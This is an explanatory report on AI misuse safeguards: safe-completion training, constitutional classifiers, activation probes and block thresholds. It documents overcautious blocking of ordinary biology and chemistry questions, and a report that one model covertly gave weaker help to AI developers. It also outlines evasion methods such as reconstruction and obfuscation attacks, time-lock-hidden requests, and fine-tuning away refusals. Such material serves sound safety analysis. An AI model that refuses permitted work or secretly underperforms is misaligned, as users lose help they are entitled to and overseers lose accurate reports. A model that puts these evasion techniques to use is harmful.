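Deliberative alignment, as OpenAI first used it, still taught the model to either comply or refuse. This works poorly for dual-use requests, where a general answer may be safe but a detailed one dangerous. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) show in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* that the model's decision can depend heavily on wording. OpenAI's o3 fully answered a technical question about igniting a pyrotechnic material but refused a blunter question asking for the same information.

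The OpenAI team's alternative, safe-completion training, is based on the safety of the answer instead of the apparent intent of the request. OpenAI built it on top of deliberative alignment and used it for GPT-5, released in August 2025. The company first had to change its policy. Its rules on wrongdoing had depended on whether a user was seeking advice or instructions for it, and now depend on whether the answer would make harm materially easier to carry out. Under the new rules, the model may give a broad overview of how car thieves operate, but not detailed instructions. It should still refuse if the user states a clear intention to do harm.

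During supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to choose between a direct answer, a safe completion that stays general, and a refusal that offers a reason and an alternative. Reinforcement learning then uses this reward:

*Reward = helpfulness × safety*

The helpfulness and safety scores each run from 0 to 1, and the reward is their product. A detailed answer to a dangerous request might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. If the model explains the refusal and suggests something safe that serves the user's purpose, it might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. Helpfulness therefore can't make up for a seriously unsafe answer, and a needlessly unhelpful refusal also loses reward.

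The researchers tested the method by training two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT conversations. The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use requests and about as safe on malicious ones overall, though slightly less safe on malicious requests for help with illegal activity. The researchers also found GPT-5 safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use requests and 10 points on malicious ones. Those two models differ in many other ways, so the matched pair is better evidence for the method.

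Human reviewers, who had not seen OpenAI's policy, judged answers to 2,000 prompts.

| Human judgement | Matched pair: refusal training | Matched pair: safe completions | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers rated safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Comparisons won on helpfulness | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

The remaining failures also became less serious. On 620 biology prompts, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

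Some of the gain in helpfulness reflects how OpenAI measured it. The automated scale gave a bare refusal the lowest possible score, so a model that explains its refusals will score higher on malicious requests even if it reveals nothing else. The prompts also came from ordinary traffic, so the results provide little evidence of how well the model resists a determined attacker. Someone might still split a harmful task into steps that each seem safe, which the Frontier Model Forum lists among the tactics that can defeat trained refusals.

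Other developers and researchers have moved in a similar direction. Yuan and colleagues note that Anthropic, in its system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reported preferring responses that were more helpful as well as compliant with policy. *ALTSTEER* (2026) steers a model to explain its refusals and offer constructive alternatives, without changing which requests it refuses.

### Why refusal training has to be repeated

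Refusal training changes a model's weights, so a developer can't simply transfer the results to a new model with different weights. The developer can reuse its policies, example requests and reward models, but they may work less well on the new model. In Pathmanathan and Huang's experiments, reasoning from the same teacher model produced different levels of safety in different student models. A new model may also have abilities that the old safety examples don't cover.

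Developers keep adding training examples as people discover new jailbreaks. The Frontier Model Forum warns that this can make a model so cautious that it declines legitimate medical questions. After each round of training, developers therefore need to test for false refusals as well as for the jailbreak the training was meant to fix.

Later fine-tuning can undo refusal training. Businesses often fine-tune a finished model on their own data to teach it a house style or a specialist task. If the data is harmful, it can quickly remove refusals. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers, the attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates to the weights, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

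The refusals disappeared quickly partly because they depended on only a few words. Fine-tuning changed the model's predictions most at the start of its answers, where safety training had also had the most effect. Earlier studies had found that even harmless data can weaken refusals, so a business may make its model less safe without meaning to. Qi and colleagues reduced the damage with a training method that limits how much the model's predictions for the first few tokens can change.

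The Frontier Model Forum suggests that companies offering fine-tuning as a service screen customers, scan their data for harmful examples, and test the model before and after fine-tuning. A company loses the option of running these checks once it publishes a model's weights.

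## Screening conversations with separate classifiers

A safety classifier is a separate AI system that checks for dangerous requests, a job that refusal training leaves to the model answering them. The developer can retrain the classifier without changing the main model, so fixing a gap in the safeguards doesn't risk making that model worse at coding or history. For example, Anthropic repaired Fable 5 in June 2026 with a new classifier.

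Early classifiers did poorly against attackers. In their 2024 paper *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues tried to stop a model from helping with a single task, building a bomb. Safety training and existing input and output classifiers all failed. A classifier the researchers designed specifically for this problem did better in some respects but also failed.

Anthropic had more success with Constitutional Classifiers, which it published in early 2025. In January 2026, it published a version that takes much less compute to run.

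### Turning written rules into training data

The design takes its name from a constitution, which here means a written list of the content a classifier should block and the content it should allow. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) includes one for chemical weapons. A classifier following it blocks help with obtaining, producing or dispersing the most tightly controlled chemicals, and allows topics such as common medicines, cooking and school laboratory work. The classifier also allows content about crimes such as counterfeiting money, because it screens only for chemical weapons and other safeguards have to handle the rest.

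Anthropic turns the constitution into a working safeguard in four steps:

1. A language model without safety training writes requests in every category of the constitution, along with answers to them. Another model removes any accidental refusals.
2. Software varies the examples by translating them, rewording them and recasting them in the style of known jailbreaks.
3. Anthropic adds a pool of ordinary harmless requests from contractors.
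4. It fine-tunes two language models on all these examples, one to judge users' prompts and the other to judge the main model's answers.

Including the examples generated from the harmless rules helps the classifiers avoid false refusals, and it also improved their robustness to attacks by over 40%. A classifier that can't reliably distinguish school chemistry from weapons chemistry needs a high threshold to avoid blocking students, but that threshold also lets more attacks through.

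The researchers also got better results by starting from a base model than from a chat model. They suspect that the chat model's safety training had already taught it a definition of harm different from the constitution's. For example, it might treat every discussion of explosives as dangerous when the constitution covers only chemical weapons.

### Stopping an answer midway

The input classifier checks the prompt before the main model responds. It blocks dangerous requests. It also blocks attempts to teach the model a cipher or private code, even for a harmless purpose, because the output classifier receives only the answer and may be unable to interpret one written in code.

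After each token the model writes, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off if the estimate passes a threshold. This lets users start reading immediately instead of waiting for a check on the finished text.

The system can't take back a decision to stop, so a brief false alarm does as much damage as a lasting one. To reflect this, the researchers trained the output classifier on its highest estimate so far:

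*Score at token t = highest estimate at any token up to t*

Training on this score from the beginning was unstable because the classifier learned from only one token in each example. The researchers instead started by training on the separate estimates and gradually switched to the highest one.

The output classifier sometimes stops an answer too late. Sharma and colleagues ran the system on 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts and checked the text that a user would have seen before the classifier stopped it. In 117 cases (about 1.2%), that text already contained harmful information.

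Faults in the surrounding software can also let answers through. One tester appeared to have found a universal jailbreak, until the researchers discovered that an error had let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer.

### Tests of the 2025 system

Anthropic first tested a prototype that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It invited 405 people to attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by the classifiers, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Anthropic's announcement post, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that 183 active participants together spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on the attacks over two months.

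The participants had to use a single technique to get answers to ten forbidden questions. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of an answer from a model without safeguards. None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions. Under a stricter standard that required full detail, none succeeded on more than five.

The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The result was therefore evidence that classifiers could withstand a long attack, but not that the model would remain useful with them in place.

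To compare the layers of defence, the researchers ran a random tenth of the testers' prompts against different versions of the system. The attack success rate was about 16% with no safeguards, 14% with safety training, 2% with the input classifier added and 0.5% with both classifiers. The rate without safeguards was probably so low because testers had changed their questions to get past the classifiers, which made the answers less harmful.

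Partial protection may still help against projects with many steps. Sharma and colleagues describe a 50-step process in which a person has a 95% chance of completing each step with a full answer and a 50% chance with a half-detailed one. Based on their best tester's results, they assumed that an attacker would get a full answer 60% of the time and a half-detailed one otherwise.

*Chance of completing one step = 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 50% = 77%*

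Someone using an unguarded model would complete all 50 steps about 8% of the time (0.95⁵⁰), compared with about two times in a million (0.77⁵⁰) with the guarded model. The calculation probably overstates the protection, because it treats the steps as independent and doesn't account for attackers who notice a failure and ask again.

For the next version, Anthropic expanded the harmless rules, narrowed the subject to chemical weapons and used a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, for the classifiers. In a test with 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts, the attack success rate was 86% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone and 4.4% with the classifiers. Adding the classifiers increased compute by 23.7%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, they caused 19 more refusals, an increase of 0.38 percentage points that was not statistically significant.

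The effect is larger than average for people who ask about chemistry. On a set of chemistry conversations from real users, Claude refused 3.6% by itself and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. The classifiers also wrongly flagged 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, compared with 1.5% of those in MMLU, an easier test. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes, which suggests that the small ones had too little knowledge of chemistry.

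In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a system designed to block questions about chemical weapons. Over a week, 339 people who passed at least one of the eight levels spent about 3,700 hours on it. No one passed all eight in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

Anthropic points out that the challenge was easier than a real attack because an automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, and the company didn't update the classifiers during the week. But a real attacker could keep trying for longer than a week.

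### Judging the whole exchange

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attack that exploited the separation between the input and output classifiers. In a reconstruction attack, the user scatters pieces of a harmful request through harmless material, such as a long computer program, and has the model reassemble them. In an output obfuscation attack, the model disguises its answer with metaphors or substitute words, so the answer looks innocent to a classifier that hasn't seen the prompt.

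These disguises also make the model less capable. When the researchers applied two such attacks to questions from GPQA, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one and to 49% with the other. The gap between the two suggests that attackers could find other disguises that reduce accuracy less.

Anthropic's solution was an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and then reads the answer alongside it as the model writes. If the prompt sets up a code, the classifier can use that code to interpret the answer. The researchers didn't need a new training method, because their existing input classifier also worked well on whole exchanges.

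Testers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the older design and two in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier, which is less than half the rate. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got at least half-detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. However, the exchange classifier cost 50% more to run because a larger model had to process every answer.

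### Reading the model's internal activity

Anthropic then cut the cost by reusing calculations that the main model already performs. As a language model processes each token, it produces long lists of numbers called activations, which carry information about the text so far. A probe is a very small classifier that reads these numbers instead of the text:

*Probability of harm at token t = σ(W · ψₜ + b)*

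Here ψₜ is the list of activations at token t, W is a list of weights, one for each activation, and b is a constant. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, then adds the results and b to get a score, z. The function σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts the score into a probability, so a score of 0 means 50% and a score of 3 means about 95%. Training finds values of W and b that separate harmful exchanges from harmless ones.

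A probe needs very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe that reads every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, would need about 377,000 operations per token. Running the smaller Gemma 3 4B as a separate classifier would take about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

The basic probe can overreact to a single odd word. To prevent this, the researchers averaged its scores over 16 consecutive tokens during training and used a similar running average afterwards.

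Another difficulty is that each training label applies to a whole exchange. Two conversations may open identically, with only one later becoming harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of 50% for the shared opening, even though the opening is harmless. The researchers therefore gave each token a different weight in training:

*Weight of token t = exp(z̄ₜ ÷ τ) ÷ sum of exp(z̄ ÷ τ) over all tokens*

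In this formula, z̄ₜ is the averaged score at token t, and τ controls how strongly training concentrates on the highest scores. Tokens with low scores get little weight, so the probe is barely penalized for scoring the opening as harmless. A confident false alarm in a harmless conversation is penalized heavily.

The best probe let through about 1.4% of attacks when tested on about 7,000 exchanges saved from earlier red teaming. It almost matched a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, though it flagged harmless scientific requests more often. The two tended to make different mistakes, so combining them worked better than using either alone. However, the people who wrote those attacks weren't trying to fool this probe.

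### Escalating suspicious exchanges

In the complete system, which Anthropic built for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe screens every exchange. If its score passes a threshold, the system escalates the exchange to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 and combines the two scores:

*Final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score*

Suppose the probe gives an exchange a score of 2 and the classifier gives it −3. The final score is 1.10 − 1.35 = −0.25, equivalent to a probability of about 44%. Whether the system blocks the exchange depends on the developer's final threshold.

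A false alarm in the first stage uses some extra computing time but doesn't cause a refusal by itself, so the developer can let the probe flag many more exchanges than the system should block. Anthropic tested the system on a month of Sonnet 4.5 traffic in a shadow deployment, in which the system scores real conversations without affecting them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the complete system flagged 0.05%, or about one in 110 escalated exchanges.

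The average cost of a two-stage system is:

*Average overhead = first-stage cost + share escalated × second-stage cost*

If a first stage that uses almost no compute escalates 5.5% of exchanges to a classifier that uses 20% as much compute as the main model, the average overhead is 0.055 × 20% = 1.1%. Running that classifier on every exchange would add 20%.

The formula also accounts for the large amount of compute the probe saved. An earlier two-stage system from Anthropic used a small language model as its first stage, which needed about a third as much compute as the second, and escalated about 10% of traffic. Its average compute was therefore 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times that of the second stage, and most of this went to the first stage. A probe that uses almost no compute and escalates 5.5% of traffic lowers the average to about 0.055, a reduction close to the eightfold one that Cunningham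 and colleagues report.

### Results of the newer system

Cunningham and colleagues compare four systems, including their own version of the 2025 design.

| System | Compute, relative to 2025 design | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 100% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 queries | 0.038% |
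| Two stages, no probe | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 queries | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 queries | 0.050% |

Testers spent about 1,700 hours attacking the final system. None found a jailbreak that made it answer all eight target queries with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

Anthropic's headline 40-fold reduction in compute is relative to the exchange classifier, which uses the most compute of the four. Relative to the 2025 design, the reduction is about 29-fold. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that the new system would add roughly 1% to the compute needed for Claude Opus 4.0 traffic.

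The baseline matters even more for refusals. Anthropic describes the 0.05% rate as an 87% drop from the original system, but it calculated that drop from the 0.38-point increase in the 2025 test, which used a small sample and different rules. The drop is about a third when measured against the 0.073% in the table. The final system also refuses slightly more than the two intermediate ones, so the probe's main benefit is that it uses little compute.

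The 0.05% figure includes everything the system flagged, harmful or not, so false refusals were at most 0.05% of all traffic. The false refusal rate could still be much higher among chemists or biologists, as it was in 2025.

The vulnerability counts are small enough for luck to matter. At the 2025 design's rate, testers would have found about four vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, so finding only one is weak evidence of an improvement. The evidence is stronger for the three newer systems together. Testers found eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with about 19 expected at the 2025 design's rate.

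A bounty programme can also miss attacks that more skilled people would find. None of the paid testers found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system that had no probe, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

### What Google DeepMind and OpenAI disclose

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's experiments with probes that look for cyber misuse in the user's prompt alone. These experiments informed the probes that Google DeepMind now runs in Gemini. The paper's two-stage system allows a prompt if the probe's score is low, flags it if the score is high, and sends it to a second language model if the score is in between. Anthropic's system instead runs a second check on every exchange that scores above its first threshold. Combining a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a slightly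 lower error than using Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error were wide.

The Google researchers found that the simplest probes failed on long prompts. A probe that averaged its scores over the whole prompt missed 99% of the attacks in long prompts, because a short harmful passage barely affected the average. The probe they chose for further tests uses the highest score from any window of ten tokens, and it missed 3%. Training an ordinary probe on long prompts also worked, but raised the training cost 22-fold.

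Disguised attacks were much harder to catch. When another model rewrote harmful requests as stories, the chosen probe missed 42% of them and Flash missed 21%. Anthropic argues that a model's internal activity is much harder for an attacker to manipulate than its final output. Google's result is a reason to be less confident of this, at least for probes that read only prompts about hacking.

Kramár and colleagues also found harmless cybersecurity questions difficult to separate from attacks. The chosen probe flagged 6.7% of the harmless questions, and Flash flagged 14%. The researchers had picked questions that resemble attacks, so these rates aren't comparable with Anthropic's rate of 0.05% on ordinary traffic.

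OpenAI has described the structure of its system but published less about how well the classifiers perform. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI's earlier systems used a fast first stage to identify the topic, such as biology, and then ran a check that used more compute. Anthropic's first stage looks for signs of a jailbreak instead. A topic filter is easier to understand, but it sends every ordinary biology question to the second stage.

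With GPT-5.6, OpenAI added activation classifiers, which monitor the model's internal activity and can stop an unsafe answer while the model is writing it. NeuralTrust, a security company that summarised OpenAI's documentation, says the system pauses the answer while a separate check decides whether to block it or let it continue. If the classifier flagged a safe answer by mistake, pausing it does less harm than stopping it permanently.

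OpenAI reports that the cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those for earlier models. It acknowledges that they also hinder harmless users, who can retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. The tenfold increase could reflect better detection, a more cautious threshold or both.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and credits new training techniques for the improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that OpenAI runs its jailbreak tests on the main model without the classifiers that protect it in production. The scores therefore don't measure how many attacks the classifiers would stop or how many harmless requests they would block.

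### Harm spread over many conversations

A classifier that judges one exchange at a time can miss a harmful project split across several conversations. OpenAI therefore also runs automated systems that look for unsafe patterns across conversations. For Astra, it expanded the context that its monitoring covers for high-risk users and trained the model to refuse more kinds of requests from their accounts. This monitoring requires the company to store and connect a person's conversations, which reduces their privacy. It also works less well if an attacker divides the project among several accounts or several companies' models.

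### Models that run without classifiers

Classifiers protect a model only while the developer controls how it runs. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it without the developer's classifiers. The same is true of probes, which read the model's activations but are not part of it.

Developers of downloadable models therefore have to rely on changes to the model itself. Refusal training is one option, but users can undo it by fine-tuning. Developers can also try to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model or leave it out of the training data. Sharma and colleagues note that removal often fails to erase the knowledge completely and that filtering the training data is less flexible than updating a classifier.

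### Theoretical limits of filtering

Some attacks may be impossible for any fast external filter to detect. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved this for certain models by using time-lock puzzles, which hide a message cryptographically. These puzzles are quick to create, but opening one takes a large, predictable amount of computation.

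An attacker can hide a harmful request in a puzzle that the model has enough computing power to solve, and the model may then follow the request. A filter that runs much faster than the model can't solve the puzzle, or even distinguish the prompt from a harmless one. A filter powerful enough to solve it would need about as much computing power as the model, and the developer would also have to make sure the filter was safe.

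The proof depends on several assumptions:

- Time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers believe but haven't proved.
- The filter is significantly faster than the model and can't read its weights or internal activity while screening prompts.
- The model opens the hidden message and follows it. The researchers constructed such a model for the proof, and acknowledge that its behaviour may be contrived.

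The theorem therefore establishes that some models would defeat every filter of this kind, but not that existing models do. Ball and colleagues reply that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until someone exploited them. They cite a 2016 attack on the Ethereum blockchain, in which a thief stole over $60 million using a flaw that had seemed purely theoretical.

The first theorem doesn't apply to filters that read the answer as well as the prompt, since the hidden request may become obvious in the model's answer. Ball and colleagues therefore proved a second result for filters that see both, even filters with more computing power than the model. They assume that no efficient filter can recognise the harm in the answer, and their example is a complex business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain customers. They accept that output filters are easy to build when harmful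 answers are easy to identify, and instructions for making a known chemical weapon are probably closer to that case.

Another reason the first theorem doesn't apply to Constitutional Classifiers++ is that its probe reads the model's internal activity. Ball and colleagues conclude that external filters can't guarantee safety without access to the model's internals. They don't prove that this access is enough, and in Google's tests, probes with it still missed many disguised attacks.

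## Choosing how cautiously to block

A safety classifier gives each exchange a score, and the developer chooses the threshold above which the system blocks it. Changing the threshold takes no retraining, so a developer can make the same classifier strict in one product and lenient in another. But if the classifier gives school biology and weapons research similar scores, no threshold will separate them reliably. A stricter threshold will block more school biology, and a more lenient one will allow more weapons research.

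### What moving the threshold does

With a lower threshold, the system blocks more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. The table shows this trade-off for two hypothetical classifiers. Both give harmless requests an average score of 0. Harmful requests average 3 with the weaker classifier and 4 with the better one. Within each group, the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds lie within one point of the average.

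| Threshold | Harmless requests blocked (both classifiers) | Harmful requests missed (weaker classifier) | Harmful requests missed (better classifier) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 15.9% | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| 1.5 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 0.6% |
| 2.0 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 2.3% |
| 2.5 | 0.6% | 30.9% | 6.7% |

Raising the weaker classifier's threshold from 1 to 2 stops it from blocking most of the harmless requests it had blocked, but lets through about seven times as many harmful ones as before. No threshold brings both of its error rates below 6.7%. The better classifier gets both down to 2.3% because it separates harmful and harmless requests more widely. A company that announces fewer false refusals may have improved its classifier or just raised the threshold, and outsiders can't tell which unless they also know how many harmful requests the classifier now misses.

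The best threshold depends on how bad each mistake is. If p is the probability that a request is harmful, blocking it does less expected damage than answering it when:

*p × cost of a missed harm > (1 − p) × cost of a false refusal*

Blocking and allowing a request are equally bad on average when p, the chance that the request is harmful, equals the severity of a false refusal divided by the combined severity of a false refusal and a missed harm. If a developer considers a missed harm 10,000 times as bad as a false refusal, it should block anything with more than about a 0.01% chance of being harmful, including requests it knows are 99.9% likely to be innocent.

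Two features of Fable 5 lower that break-even point. The model is more capable, so a missed harm could be worse, and blocked users usually get an answer from a weaker model, so a false refusal harms them less. But the formula can't settle where to set the threshold, because no one can reliably quantify the harm of a biological attack, and a skilled attacker tries to make p look smaller than it is.

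### Why most blocks are mistaken

Harmful conversations are rare, so most of the conversations that even a very accurate classifier blocks are harmless. Suppose 100 out of 10 million conversations are harmful, and a classifier catches 95% of those. The table uses false refusal rates of 0.05% and 0.38%, the headline figures Anthropic published for its newer and older Constitutional Classifiers. The other numbers are made up.

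| | 0.05% of harmless conversations blocked | 0.38% of harmless conversations blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations stopped | 95 | 95 |
| Harmful conversations missed | 5 | 5 |
| Harmless conversations blocked | About 5,000 | About 38,000 |
| Share of blocks that are correct | 1.9% | 0.25% |

At the lower rate, fewer than one block in 50 is correct, and at the higher rate, one in 400 is. For half of the blocks to be correct, the classifier could wrongly block only about one harmless conversation in 105,000.

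The classifier is useful even with these proportions, because a blocked conversation in the first column is almost 1,900 times as likely to be harmful as one picked at random. But a company that banned every user after a single block would ban more than 50 innocent people for each guilty one, which is a good reason to respond to a block with something mild, such as a fallback.

If the stricter setting caught 99 of the 100 harmful conversations instead of 95, it would also block 33,000 more harmless ones, or 8,250 for each additional harmful one caught. A developer would accept that only if it considered a missed harm more than 8,250 times as bad as a false refusal.

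Anthropic also charges customers for some requests that its biology classifiers block before the model has written anything, according to its help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. The company does this to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and only in categories where it says its false positive rates are lowest. If harmful requests are as rare as in the example, most of the customers charged would still be innocent.

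### Anthropic's safety margin

Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless as a safety margin, so a request "has to look very clearly safe" to get through. The company made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

Anthropic's main reason was the model's ability. In its launch announcement, the company argued that models of this class could give attackers help they couldn't get from sources such as search engines. It also expected people who could profit from that help, such as cybercriminals, to try hard to get past the safeguards.

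A wide margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. On the earlier table's scale, a disguise that lowers a harmful request's score from 3 to 1.5 would get it past a threshold of 2 but not a threshold of 1. A slight disguise may unlock only requests that were already inside the margin, and Anthropic put every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by the end of June 2026 in this minor category. The margin doesn't protect against a technique that makes a dangerous request look completely ordinary.

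The margin can stay wide even as the classifier improves. Anthropic chose a wider cybersecurity margin for Fable 5.1 because that model was better at hacking, yet reported fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. Fable 5.1's safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5. Anthropic defines false positives as uses that the classifier "is not intended to block", which may exclude harmless requests in the margin that it blocks on purpose. Users would still experience those blocks as false refusals.

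### What a per-session figure leaves out

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. A typical customer can use this figure to estimate how often to expect an interruption, but it isn't the false refusal rate, because it includes correct blocks and counts sessions instead of harmless requests.

A session can be one question or a day of programming. If every session had one request, blocks in 5% of sessions would mean that 5% of requests were blocked. With 20 requests per session, each with the same independent chance of a block, only about 0.26% of requests would be blocked.

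The damage from a block also varies by session. After a fallback in Claude's apps, the conversation stays with the weaker model until the user switches back, so a block on the first message can affect every later answer. Switching back may not help, because the original request is still in the conversation and can trigger the classifier again. The classifiers also check files, search results and stored memories, so text the user never typed can trigger them.

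Customers who build on Anthropic's programming interface (API) had a worse experience. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from deeplearning.ai, their flagged requests were refused unless the developer had enabled a fallback.

An average over all sessions also doesn't show who gets blocked. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small outside study, tested Fable 5 on 120 multiple-choice questions from the academic test MMLU, 15 from each of eight subjects. Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

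| Subject | Questions Fable 5 blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

Overall, Fable 5 blocked 36% of the questions, including one about natural selection in giraffes. That percentage depends on the mix of subjects and is a poor guide to ordinary use. The differences between subjects are more informative. A philosophy student could have used Fable 5 without noticing the safeguards, while a biology student would have run into them constantly.

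With only 15 questions per subject, the gap between high-school biology and virology could be chance, and a score of zero is compatible with a true rate of almost 20%. The computer security result also covers only textbook knowledge. A practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief found that terms central to routine defensive work triggered the fallback far more often than the 5% Anthropic had reported. The practitioner mistakenly called that 5% a false-positive rate, but the complaint shows that people in an affected field can learn little from an average over all customers.

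A count of fallbacks would have missed some interventions. Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5, at launch, could deliberately give weaker help to people developing advanced AI models without telling them. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Users can't report a mistaken intervention they don't know about, so complaints would have been a poor guide to its accuracy. Anthropic's help page now lists these requests among those that visibly fall back to another model.

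### How Anthropic revised its biology safeguards

Before Fable 5, Anthropic's biology classifiers blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. Anthropic said it no longer relied on that approach because it was concerned about well-resourced groups seeking help with dangerous research, and because its models had become better at practical science. In one test, Mythos-class models predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy. They outperformed specialised protein models, although Anthropic hadn't trained them for the task.

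Anthropic therefore gave Fable 5 a classifier that came close to banning biology queries. At launch, the company said that "most" biology and chemistry requests would go to Opus 4.8. In August, it said the original setting had blocked almost all biology queries, which is closer to what the outside test had found.

Constantin (2026) recounts in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the block soon became a running joke. Users also reported that harmless requests set off the safeguards and that some sessions stopped mid-task. Silicon Canals reported that Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who had recently joined Anthropic, conceded that the safeguards were "a little too trigger-happy for launch". In response to the criticism, Anthropic promised to reduce false positives in biology and pointed to a separate programme through which approved biologists could use Mythos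 5.

Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in much more detail. Experts inside and outside the company commented on the changes. Anthropic then produced new training data, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use research.

The new classifier reached Claude's apps and Anthropic's own developer platform on August 6, about eight weeks after Fable 5 launched, though the model had been offline for nearly three of those weeks. By August 7, Anthropic had reported that biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in its testing. The change mostly helped with everyday health and school questions, but doctors and nurses could also get more help with clinical tasks. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, which by then was Opus 5.

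Most blocks are normally mistaken, so most of the fallbacks that disappeared were probably false refusals. But the system may also have begun to miss more harmful requests, and the 85% figure doesn't measure that. In the illustrative example, where 95 of 5,095 blocks were correct, an 85% drop would leave about 764 blocks. Those could include all 95 harmful conversations or none of them.

Anthropic describes a real improvement in the classifier's ability to tell harmless requests from dual-use ones, along with a narrower safety margin. The retraining makes this plausible, since a developer that only wanted to be more lenient could have moved the threshold. But the company's announcement gives no figures for several things that would test the claim:

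- the share of harmful biology requests that the old and new classifiers miss
- the attack success rate of jailbreaks against each version
- the time that testers spent attacking the new version, and what they found
- the false refusal rate that remains for students, clinicians and researchers

The missing jailbreak results matter most, because attackers can disguise their requests as any harmless use that Anthropic writes into the rules. A classifier could therefore do well on plainly worded harmful requests and still be easier to fool than its predecessor.

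The danger that Anthropic cited is more than hypothetical. In September 2026, *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* (Campbell, 2026) covered a collection of misuse cases that the company had published. Such cases support keeping some block on professional research, but they don't show how wide it should be or whether the August version would stop a more careful attempt.

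### Releasing early or waiting for precision

Anthropic expected a more precise biology classifier to take weeks or months. It could have held Fable 5 back until then, but it released the model with a broad block so that people in other fields could use it. The revision's timing fits that estimate, although the work might have gone faster or slower without a public release.

The broad block left most biologists better off than a delay would have. They could use Fable 5 for programming or writing and still get biology answers from an Opus model. With a delay, they would have had only the Opus model. Early release also gave Anthropic real conversations to learn from, and the company began requiring 30 days of data retention for all traffic on models of this class, partly to identify false positives.

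Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) points out that that requirement overrode any existing agreement under which Anthropic would keep none of a business customer's data. Forrester also objects that Anthropic alone decides how sensitive the safeguards are, so research and security teams around the world must work within the company's view of acceptable risk, with no real public oversight. A later release would still have left that decision to Anthropic, but customers would have had fewer mistaken blocks to work around.

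Those workarounds may weaken the safeguards. Forrester predicts that the first document security teams share about Fable 5 will be a list of prompts that avoid its fallbacks. If a model keeps blocking their work, even people who would never misuse it have a reason to look for jailbreaks, which attackers can then use. The safety margin is meant to make jailbreaks harder, but one that is too wide may lead more people to attempt them.

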